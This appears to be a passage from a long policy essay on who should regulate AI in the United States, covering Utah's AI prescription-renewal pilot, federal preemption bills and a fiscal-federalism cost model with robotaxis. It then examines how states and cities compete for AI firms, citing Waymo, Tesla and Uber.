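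Sampling is also slow to reveal a fault that appears later. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and a software update makes five of them wrong each week. A reviewer who checks a random tenth has a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. The chance rises to 88 percent after four weeks, but by then about 20 patients have had the wrong treatment. The agreement requires all parties to sign any amendment to Nolla's proposal, so an update needs official consent only if it departs from what the proposal describes.

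Some of the protection comes from accountability for harm. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the company must insure itself or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI. Its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. It must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and all prescriptions then return to full physician review.

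### Objections from doctors, and the FDA's silence

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot from news reports when the pilot launched in January 2026. In the spring, 11 members asked the state to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions. Speaking for himself, Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, described the state's message to them as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don’t have a say in it", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). At the time, none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor.

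The responsible agency, the division that licenses doctors, signed the agreement, but the state had left out the people with clinical knowledge. The board and the office have since formed a joint working group, and independent clinicians now review each clinical proposal before anybody signs. The state has asked the board for help with about 40 more applications, and a small office will find it hard to give each one the attention that Doctronic received after the complaints.

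Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, raised different problems. She thought the pilot deserved serious analysis, but there was little information on how well the system performed and no plan for an independent evaluation, and Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for harm (Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). She also said that a patient who skips the visit loses a chance for preventive care. The state has acted on the evaluation and the liability terms, and Mello is now on its list of healthcare AI advisers. Changing the software cannot make up for the lost visit, although patients must see a clinician after a limited number of refills.

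The federal position is still uncertain. Utah can suspend its own rules on who practises medicine, but it can't waive federal law, which requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed by law. Putting a physician's name on each order is meant to meet that requirement, but the argument that it does is weaker once the AI sends prescriptions the physician has not seen.

Doctronic's software may also be a medical device, because a chatbot that deals with patients and acts on its own conclusions falls outside the exclusion for decision support. The company regards its product as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A later commissioner could reverse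 that enforcement decision, and if an injured patient sued, a court might still have to decide whether the software is a medical device.

Congress could settle the matter by passing the Healthy Technology Act, a House bill introduced in January 2025 that would let an AI system count as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. A Utah agreement doesn't determine whether a prescription is valid in other states. Until something like the bill passes, pharmacies that operate nationally take a legal risk when they fill prescriptions that rest on one state's permission, as Quarles & Brady's *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* warns.

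## The costs of many rulebooks and the case for one

Doctronic's agreement with Utah does not apply in other states. To renew prescriptions in Colorado or Texas without a doctor, it would need permission under that state's law, and officials there would probably ask the same questions about the same software. The cost of answering them repeatedly is the main argument for a single national rulebook. Economists studied the choice between local and national control long before AI, mostly to decide which level of government should run services such as parks and schools.

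### Oates on local choice

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the American economist Wallace Oates compared a national government that provides the same level of a service everywhere with local governments that each choose their own level. He showed that local choice leaves people at least as well off if local provision costs no more than national provision and its effects stay inside each locality, a result economists call the decentralisation theorem. A uniform national level may be better if repeating the work in each locality is expensive, or if one place's decision harms or benefits its neighbours (a spillover).

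The same reasoning applies to AI if the "level" is how strict the rules are. A majority of Minneapolis's council wanted a paid monitor in every robotaxi, while Texas forbids its cities to regulate robotaxis at all. One rule for both would disappoint at least one of them. But a company that has to satisfy both must prepare two applications, and a car that one city approves may cause trouble in the next city.

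### An example with ten cities

Suppose ten cities each choose how strictly to regulate robotaxis, on a scale from 0 to 10. Five prefer a strictness of 2 and five prefer 8. A city with a rule other than the one it prefers loses $1 million times the square of the difference, so a large mismatch does far more harm than a small one.

The best single rule is 5. It is 3 points from what each city wants, so each city loses $9 million and the total loss is $90 million. If each city sets its own rule, that loss disappears, but every firm needs ten approvals instead of one. The nine extra approvals cost each firm $36 million, at $4 million each. Local rules are therefore $18 million cheaper than the national rule with two firms, whose extra approvals cost $72 million, but $18 million more expensive with three, whose extra approvals cost $108 million.

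More competition therefore strengthens the case for one rulebook. Separate approvals can also keep competitors away, because a small firm that cannot afford $40 million will stay out of the market or serve only a city or two. Counting only the firms already in the market therefore underestimates the cost of local rules.

Suppose also that robotaxis from each of the five lenient cities do $5 million of harm in neighbouring cities, and that a rule of 5 would prevent it. With two firms, local rules then cost $97 million, and the national rule becomes cheaper.

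The cities also have options between one rulebook and ten. The five lenient cities could adopt the same rules and accept each other's approvals, and the five strict cities could do the same. Each firm would then need two approvals, only one more than under a national rule. Or the national government could set a minimum of 5 and let the strict cities share a rulebook at 8. The table compares these arrangements for two firms, in millions of dollars.

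| Arrangement | Loss from mismatch | Extra approvals | Total without spillover | Total with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national rule at 5 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Ten separate local rules | 0 | 72 | 72 | 97 |
| Two shared rulebooks, at 2 and 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 33 |
| National minimum of 5, shared rulebook at 8 | 45 | 8 | 53 | 53 |

Two shared rulebooks are by far the cheapest arrangement, partly because these invented cities fall neatly into two groups. If their preferences were spread evenly from 2 to 8, sharing would bring back some of the mismatch. If each lenient city did more than $9 million of harm to its neighbours, the national minimum would become the cheapest arrangement in the table.

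The example assumes that each city knows how strict its rules should be. Nobody knows this for a new technology, but different rules in different places can provide evidence. Justice Louis Brandeis made this argument in a 1932 Supreme Court dissent, describing a state as a laboratory that can try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. A national rule written too early would impose one guess on everybody. But we learn little from experiments unless somebody publishes and compares the results, and hospitals and robotaxi companies often keep theirs private.

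The example also wrongly assumes that a national regulator has to treat every place alike. The FDA already sets different conditions for different devices, and a national robotaxi agency could require more of cars that drive in snow. Still, Oates argued in a 1999 essay that uniformity is likely, because central officials know less about local conditions and politics makes it hard for them to treat some places better than others.

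### Who paid for the cost estimates

Figures for the cost of a patchwork of AI laws are scarce, and most come from people who want to end it. In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of technology companies, estimated that Washington would save roughly $600 billion by 2035 if federal law overrode the states' rules on AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of the saving is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

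Over 90 percent of the estimate therefore depends on a chain of guesses that state laws slow the spread of AI, that faster spread raises productivity, and that higher productivity produces taxable income. If state laws slow adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, the estimated revenue falls by roughly half. We can learn very little from the estimate about what a company spends on complying with a second state's law.

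His analysis also counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Campaigners for preemption often cite the number of bills introduced, but about eight in nine of those bills failed. Not every law applies to every company either, since a law on political deepfakes does not concern a maker of hiring software.

*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with large technology companies among its donors, estimated that if all fifty states passed different privacy laws, other states' laws would cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. The foundation was right that states would act, but about twenty have passed general privacy laws since then, and most have followed Virginia's fairly closely, which has kept many of the differences small.

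Before its privacy law took effect, California paid for its own study by Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, which estimated in 2019 that businesses would spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance. The estimate has no obvious bias towards preemption, but it covers only one law. A company that has built a system for finding and deleting customers' data can use most of it again in the next state.

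None of these studies measures the cost of one more approval for a company that already has its first, which is the figure the ten-city example needs. California's robotaxi record gives a rough idea. Even at $10 a mile, a high estimate, the 25,000 test miles for an expansion would cost $250,000, and the application fee is $3,275. The delay was probably more expensive. Waymo waited 266 days between its last two approvals, both from California agencies. A national rulebook would not have shortened that wait if it still left the two agencies to review one after the other.

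### Duplicate rules and rules that change the product

A second rulebook does the least damage when its requirements are nearly the same as the first's. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois come close to this. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a lawyer's analysis of a federal AI bill, calls their transparency provisions substantially identical. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer can satisfy all three laws by writing one framework and meeting the shortest deadline, 72 hours. Complying with all three instead of one adds a few filings and some legal advice, a trivial cost for a company with $500 million in revenue.

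A bill in New Jersey would have a much larger effect, because it would require driverless cars to carry other kinds of sensor besides cameras. Waymo's cars already have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but Tesla's rely on cameras alone. Tesla would have to redesign its cars or stay out of New Jersey, since paperwork could not satisfy the requirement. The expense of redesigning would also grow with every car it built.

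The safety argument for the bill is reasonable. Cameras work poorly in glare and fog, while radar still works, and an inspector can check whether a car has radar much more easily than whether its software is good. But the requirement would exclude a camera-only system even if it had an excellent crash record. California avoids this problem by letting a company argue for its own design in a safety case, although regulators then have to judge the argument.

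New Jersey's rule would also affect people who have no vote there. A rider in Manhattan could not take a Tesla robotaxi to Newark's airport, even if New York allowed it. Federal law does not clearly preempt the rule. It prevents a state from setting its own vehicle safety standard only where a federal standard already covers the same aspect of performance, and NHTSA has no standard for the sensors of an automated car.

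This problem is worse for trucks, because many of them cross state lines every day. A truck that meets one state's design rules but breaks the next state's cannot carry freight between the two. The American Trucking Associations has backed a bill for consistent vehicle safety rules across all states (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*).

In the hardest cases, a company cannot obey two governments at once, as would happen if one state required employers to collect applicants' race to test for bias and another forbade it. Courts treat this kind of conflict between state and federal law as a ground for preemption, but when two states conflict, neither state's law overrides the other's. The company has to run different systems or leave one of the markets. Estimates of a patchwork's cost should count these conflicts separately from duplicate filings,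 because a shared form fixes only the filings.

### Accepting another place's approval

Under mutual recognition, each government keeps its own rules but accepts products or people that another government has approved. American states do this with driving licences. Ohio and California set different tests, but a driver licensed in Ohio can drive in California on a visit without taking another test.

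The European Union extended the idea to goods after a dispute about a liqueur. Germany required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 percent alcohol, which kept out French cassis of 15 to 20 percent. In 1979 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had to admit a drink that France allowed, unless it had a good reason to refuse, such as protecting health. For cars, the EU goes further and sets common technical rules. Once one country's authority approves a type of vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it throughout the EU. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles work the same way, but each country still regulates how those vehicles operate in its traffic and local transport.

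This division would suit American robotaxis. One approval could cover whether the car detects a pedestrian, and each city or state could still decide where the cars may wait and how many may operate. The danger is that companies would apply to the most lenient authority, whose judgement would then be binding everywhere. The EU limits this danger with common technical rules, so mutual recognition works best where governments have already agreed on minimum standards. American states have no such agreement on automated vehicles.

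Governments can also share evidence without accepting each other's decisions. California, for example, credits automated trucks with some miles driven in other states. Five countries, including the United States, take part in a programme that lets a medical device maker undergo one audit of its quality system for all of them, though each country still makes its own decision about the device. A similar arrangement for AI prescribing could require Doctronic to run one supervised trial. Medical boards in other states could review the results and still make their own decisions, and the company would not have to repeat its 250 supervised renewals in each state.

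Shared templates work earlier, when legislators write the rules. In December 2023 the association of state insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states have since issued it, some with changes. Each change brings back some of the patchwork, and states may amend their versions at different times.

Congress dealt with this problem in car pollution by limiting the number of rulebooks. The Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Clean Air Act as a model of federal minimums that states may exceed. That is broadly how the Act works for factories and power plants. For new cars, only California may write its own standards, and it needs federal permission. Other states may copy California's rules exactly or keep the federal ones, so manufacturers don't face a third set. This is close to the two shared rulebooks in the ten-city example. But the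 arrangement depends on federal support, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling several of California's permissions.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress first tried to stop states regulating AI in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill. It covered AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, so states would have lost most of their power over both the development and use of AI. It set no federal standard to replace state rules. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In the law journal article *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) calls the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium. Supporters then tried to use the annual defence bill and failed again in December, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is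 fighting a losing battle*.

Later attempts differ mainly in which state laws they would reach.

| Attempt | State rules it targets | State rules it would leave alone | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Any AI law the administration considers "onerous" | No general exemption for rules on uses | In force, but cannot itself cancel a state law |
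| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development, and undue burdens on lawful uses | General laws on fraud and child protection, zoning, a state's own use of AI | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of any model, for three years | General laws, and rules on use after deployment | Discussion draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
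| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, and rules for deployers and users | Sponsors rewriting it so that stronger state laws survive |
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | Rules on the design, construction and performance of automated vehicles | Registration, licensing, insurance and traffic law | No bipartisan agreement in committee as of June |

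President Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025, nine days after the defence bill effort collapsed. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over once they have paid for building networks. The order draws no firm line between developing and using AI, and in April the Justice Department went to court against Colorado's 2024 Act, which regulated uses.

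The White House framework of 20 March 2026 treats the development of AI as an interstate matter that states should leave to Congress, but it would let states keep enforcing ordinary laws against people who misuse AI. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported.

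### Where development ends and use begins

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. A summary from Trahan's office describes the state laws it would displace as those "specifically targeting the development of AI models", while the draft uses the words "specifically regulating". Development includes choosing what to train a model for, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

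The sponsors named a fairly short list of state laws they meant to preempt. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it included the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another on labelling AI content. Critics thought a court would preempt more than that. Bullock expects judges to look at what a law does, not how its drafters describe it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

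By the same logic, the draft could displace a state rule about how chatbots treat children if a company could obey that rule only by retraining its model. Bullock also thinks the draft would almost certainly displace the Texas AI law and Colorado's 2026 replacement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the same blurred boundary between developing and deploying AI. Many state laws put duties on developers and deployers together, or require documents before deployment for a system that an employer will use later.

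The draft might also have affected approvals by place. It covered any AI model, not just the largest, and its definition of development included testing whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A robotaxi company does this testing when it prepares a safety case for the California DMV. The state could have answered that it regulates vehicles on its roads, not models, and the draft's exemption for use after deployment would have helped the state. But the DMV mainly judges safety before deployment, so a company would have had an argument to make in court.

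The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced on 23 July, avoids most of this trouble by listing subjects instead of relying on the word "development". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three state frontier laws as the bill's targets. The bill leaves rules for deployers and users in place, so robotaxi permits, Utah's prescribing agreements and New York City's audits of hiring software would survive. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports and help enforce the federal law.

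Oates's two conditions would draw roughly the same line. A developer trains a frontier model once for the whole country, so fifty state reviews of its training would duplicate a great deal of work. The worst harms would also cross every border. By contrast, the number of robotaxis on a street and the choice of who may prescribe medicine mainly affect local residents, who disagree about them.

The traditional division between federal and state roles fits robotaxis badly because their driver is part of the vehicle, but the SELF DRIVE Act would keep it. An earlier bill with the same name and the same division passed the House in 2017 and died in the Senate. If the 2026 bill passed, New Jersey could not impose its sensor rule. California's DMV would probably lose much of its power to assess whether a driving system is safe enough, though the state could still register the cars, require insurance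 and enforce traffic law. California would depend on the federal review, so the quality of that review matters more than how the roles are divided.

Congress has come closer to agreeing on rules for trucks. On 22 May 2026 the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a roads bill that includes a framework for automated trucks and buses. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. California's rules do not require that. The bill would also require a person on board trucks carrying certain hazardous materials and vehicles carrying mainly children. A national rulebook can therefore be stricter than the state rules it replaces.

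### The states' objections, and the new Congress

State officials from both parties have opposed preemption. Before the 2025 Senate vote, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against the moratorium. When supporters tried again that November, James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice" (Whitford 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*).

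Maroney's objection is the strongest one to the moratorium, which would have spared companies the cost of many rulebooks by leaving the country with none. In the ten-city example, this amounts to setting the national rule at 0, which gives a loss of $340 million, nearly four times the loss at 5. The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace three state laws with federal audits, reports and an official who can make detailed rules.

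Opponents of that bargain worry that if Congress fixed its standard in 2026 and AI then improved quickly, states could not respond and Congress might not. State legislators have passed AI laws every year, while Congress has mostly held hearings. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The draft's three-year limit would have reduced the risk of an outdated standard staying in force. Bullock, who supports a federal law, still thought the draft would do more harm than good because it blocked laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029.

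Other states went ahead. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, warning of fragmented regulation, but he signed it.

The November 2026 elections moved the federal debate towards a minimum standard that states could exceed. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced.

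A federal floor would protect people in states that have no frontier law, and it would reduce spillovers from those states. It would not give companies one rulebook, because each state could still go further in its own way. Courts would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". That is easy for reporting deadlines, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. It is much harder if a state requires fewer audits but publishes their full results.

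President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the threat of a veto could produce a light federal law that both sides accept. It could equally produce no law, in which case state rules would continue and the administration would have to challenge them one lawsuit at a time.

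## Competition between states and cities for AI firms

As long as states write most AI rules, officials in each state have to consider that a company may go elsewhere if it dislikes their rules. Economists and lawyers have drawn two opposite predictions from this. States may weaken their rules to attract firms, a "race to the bottom", or a large state's strict rule may spread because firms prefer to build one product for the whole country.

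### When rules weaken and when they spread

Suppose two states compete for a laboratory worth $10 million to whichever gets it. A strict safety rule is worth $4 million to the residents of any state that has one. The laboratory goes to the state with the laxer rule, or to either with equal chance if their rules match. If both states are strict, each can expect $9 million. A state that weakens its rule alone gets $10 million, so both weaken their rules and each can expect only $5 million. Neither gains by restoring its strict rule alone, because it would lose the laboratory and get only the $4 million from the rule.

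The result is different for a robotaxi company, because it has to operate where its riders are. It can serve both states, so each gets its $10 million whatever rule the other chooses, and a strict state keeps the extra $4 million. A state gains nothing by setting a looser rule than its neighbour unless the strict rule makes the service unprofitable. An AI model is more like the laboratory, since a company can train it in one state and offer it in all fifty. xAI, for example, trains its Grok models in Memphis, Tennessee. But the customers don't move, so a state can still regulate what the company offers them.

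In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called the spread of strict rules the "California effect", after the state's car emission standards. The effect requires a market too large for firms to abandon and a product that is expensive to vary by place. Suppose a company has 10 million customers, 12 percent of them in a strict state, and meeting that state's rule costs $1 a customer. Following the rule everywhere costs an extra $8.8 million, so the company will do so if keeping a separate version would cost more than that. At $5 a customer, the extra cost is $44 million, which makes a separate version much more attractive.

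Companies can cheaply vary some AI products from state to state. After Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025, the therapy app Ash closed to users there but stayed open elsewhere. A rule that requires retraining a model is much harder to confine to one state.

### Evidence from pollution and company law

Factories do respond to strict rules. Michael Greenstone (2002) studied American manufacturing plants under the Clean Air Act, which imposes tougher rules on counties whose air fails federal standards. From 1972 to 1987, those counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, so the national loss was smaller, but a race to the bottom depends on this kind of movement.

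It is less clear that states respond by weakening their rules. David Konisky (2007) examined how vigorously states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. In a race to the bottom, a state would react when its economic rivals enforce less than it does and ignore them when they enforce more. Konisky found that states reacted to their rivals, but not in this one-sided way. Federal minimum standards applied throughout, so his study offers little evidence of what states would do without them.

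Company law is a purer test because a firm can change its legal home without moving anything else. Delaware has attracted most large American companies, and in 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that it had done so by favouring managers over shareholders. Others replied that investors would pay less for companies with bad legal rules. Robert Daines (2001) compared the market values of listed firms from 1981 to 1996 and found that Delaware firms were worth more, which supports Cary's critics. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that the advantage was confined to smaller firms and had disappeared after 1996. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2003) found that states whose laws protected managers from takeovers kept more of their local companies, which is closer to Cary's view.

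These results don't settle the question for AI, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on what a firm can move. Tesla's shareholders voted in 2024 to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. But the company has to operate in San Francisco to serve riders there.

### Where robotaxis arrived first

Companies can move testing more easily than passenger service. In December 2016 California ordered Uber to stop running self-driving cars in San Francisco until it had testing permits. According to KJZZ's *Arizona Gov. Ducey Welcomes Uber's Self-Driving Pilot* (2016), Arizona required no special permit, and its governor, Doug Ducey, publicly invited the company. Uber, which had 16 self-driving cars registered in California, shipped its cars to Arizona, VOA reported.

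California lost little when Uber left. Uber was back three months later, and more than 20 other companies were testing in the state, according to Texas Public Radio's *New Bill Aims To Get More Driverless Cars On Texas Roads* (2017). Arizona fared worse after welcoming the company. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and Ducey suspended Uber's testing. Federal investigators later listed the state's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. California's permit might not have prevented the crash, because California also relied on a safety driver to take over, and the driver in Tempe was not watching the road.

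Passenger service followed a different order. The table shows when Waymo, the largest operator, began charging for driverless rides in four states.

| State | Rules before service began | First paid driverless Waymo rides |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No special testing permit in 2016 | October 2020, Phoenix area |
| California | Separate permits for testing, deployment and carrying passengers | August 2023, San Francisco |
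| Texas | No state authorisation, and no city rules allowed from 2017 | March 2025, Austin |
| Tennessee | No city rules allowed from 2017 | April 2026, Nashville |

Arizona fits the prediction that firms enter lenient states first, but Texas and Tennessee do not. Waymo had been testing in Texas since 2015, and it and General Motors testified for the 2017 law, with no one testifying against it, according to the Texas House Research Organization's *Bill analysis* (2017). Waymo still opened in San Francisco and Los Angeles before Austin. Tennessee waited almost nine years for a service that Nashville had no power to stop. The city could only fine the cars for traffic offences, as the Nashville Scene explained, and it received more than 50 complaints about stalled cars and similar problems within weeks.

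California's approvals may have delayed Waymo. The company logged more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals there between 2014 and 2023, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). But Waymo has stayed in the state. By November 2025 it was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, CBS News reported, and Waymo has since won approval for 18 counties.

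The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test self-driving vehicles with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Firms may be leaving for states with easier rules. The industry may also be shrinking, since Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and General Motors stopped funding Cruise in 2024.

Tesla's choices look more like an attempt to avoid strict rules. It began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, and in September 2026 it launched cars there with no steering wheel, according to Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). Musk has blamed slow approvals for Tesla's lack of a robotaxi service in California. Yet Reuters found that by February 2026 Tesla had not applied for any permit beyond the entry-level one and had logged no test miles in the state for six years.

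The mileage requirement alone would not keep out a company with a working system. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in ten days. Tesla also objected to California's requirements for reporting crashes and system failures. These may deter it more, because the reports would show how often its software fails. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the California DMV, told Reuters that the regulators were ready but Tesla was not. Either strict rules or unready software would keep Tesla out, so we cannot tell from its absence which matters more.

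Other companies have chosen differently. Uber and its partners Lucid and Nuro planned to open in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2026 and in Houston by mid-2027 (Gil, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*, 2026). Nevada requires a permit and limits fleet sizes, but Tesla, Waymo and Aviari all applied. In August 2026, regulators approved all three for paid service in the county that includes Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in the first year, and the others up to 1,000 each (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026).

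With four states and one dominant company, nobody can separate the effects of rules from those of weather, street layout, city size and software readiness. Phoenix is dry and has wide, regular streets, so it would have been a sensible first choice under any law.

Trucking is the better example of competition, because a freight company can choose its routes. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, while California still kept heavy automated trucks off its roads. California allowed them in 2026. Officials there may have feared losing the industry, or they may have waited until the trucks were ready.

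### Texas adds a permit

Texas has tightened its 2017 rules on driverless vehicles, whereas a race to the bottom would have kept them in place. The legislature passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025, and since 28 May 2026 companies have needed state authorisation to run commercial vehicles without a human driver. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the change to robotaxis that had blocked first responders. The Austin Monitor reports that a city official told the council that Austin, which could not regulate the cars itself, had argued for the new state requirements.

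Operating without the authorisation is a crime, but the department makes almost no judgement of safety when granting it. The company states in writing that each vehicle can obey traffic law, has a recording device, complies with federal law, can bring itself to a safe stop if the driving system fails, and has registration and insurance. It also certifies that it has given the state police a plan for emergency crews. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the department must approve an application that meets these requirements. The authorisation is free and does not expire, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

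Texas is also slower to intervene. If the department decides that a vehicle endangers the public, it must notify the company and allow a reasonable time for a fix before imposing any restriction or suspension. The danger must involve actual or likely serious bodily injury, so a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may not qualify, although cars blocking emergency crews helped prompt the tighter rules. California's DMV can act against an imminent hazard at once.

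Texas therefore moved its rules slightly closer to California's, though they remained much more lenient. By then, companies had already opened there and would have had to abandon depots and customers to leave. A state has more reason to offer easy terms before firms arrive than after they have invested.

### A California order felt elsewhere

California's strict enforcement sometimes changes how companies operate in lenient states, as when Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide after the DMV's order of November 2026. Because all its cars ran the same software, Waymo would have struggled to explain why a fault was dangerous in San Francisco but acceptable in Phoenix. This resembles the California effect, but Waymo kept its other services running, so the order's effect on other states was limited to that one fault.

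Waymo might have stopped nationwide even if California had done nothing, to avoid injuries, lawsuits or a second recall. Its cars had driven into freeway construction zones in the spring, and it had halted freeway rides in May and filed a recall covering 3,871 vehicles, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The rides had resumed only in July.

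### Colorado's retreat and the frontier laws

Colorado's decision to replace its 2024 AI Act has at least three possible causes: businesses' warnings that AI firms would leave, xAI's lawsuit and federal pressure. But legislators had already postponed the Act in 2025, before xAI sued and before President Trump's order against state AI laws, so neither the lawsuit nor the order can explain that delay.

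Competition for firms could explain why Colorado replaced its AI Act, but the threat to leave was weaker than it sounded. The Act covered companies that did business in Colorado wherever they were based, so a firm that moved its offices to Texas would still have been covered unless it gave up its Colorado customers. A legislator who fears losing jobs may give way anyway. States do not always respond in the same way, however. In the month that Colorado replaced its law, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite warnings from the technology industry.

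Other states' laws on frontier models moved towards California's. *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a University of Turku article, describes a "New California Effect" in AI law and includes California's SB 53 among its examples. In New York, this shift made the law more lenient. The bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53, though New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois later went beyond both states by requiring audits.

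Legislators copied much of this text from one another, whereas Vogel's theory concerns firms that extend one state's standard to their other markets. Here firms had little to extend, because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and one framework can satisfy all three states. Developers also lobbied for matching rules, and the president signed his order against state AI laws in the same month that Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The outcome does not show how much each of these contributed.

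### Rules that handicap a rival

Companies sometimes lobby for a strict rule because it costs a competitor more than it costs them. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons and the bootleggers who profited from the bans.

Uber has been lobbying in New Jersey and Washington, D.C., for laws that would require robotaxi services to offer human drivers on the same platform. One New Jersey draft would have required human drivers to handle 85 percent of rides for three years, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules* (2026). Uber already has drivers, but Waymo would have to recruit them or put its cars on another company's app, and Uber's is the obvious choice.

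Uber has defended its proposal publicly. Its policy chief told D.C. councillors that one driverless car displaces about four drivers, and the company argues that a market with only robotaxis would give Waymo a monopoly. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) puts the number of gig workers in the District at about 35,000, so the worry about jobs is serious. Greg Rogers of the think tank The Innovation Majority called the proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture". According to the industry newsletter rideai, Waymo says it has nothing against mixed networks but opposes a law that imposes one model.

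A mixed-fleet rule would protect some drivers, at least for a few years, but it is a poor remedy for monopoly because it would reduce Waymo's power over the cars by increasing Uber's power over the bookings. A city can help drivers without choosing a business model. The D.C. bill, for example, would spend part of the revenue it raises from robotaxis on training drivers who lose work to them.

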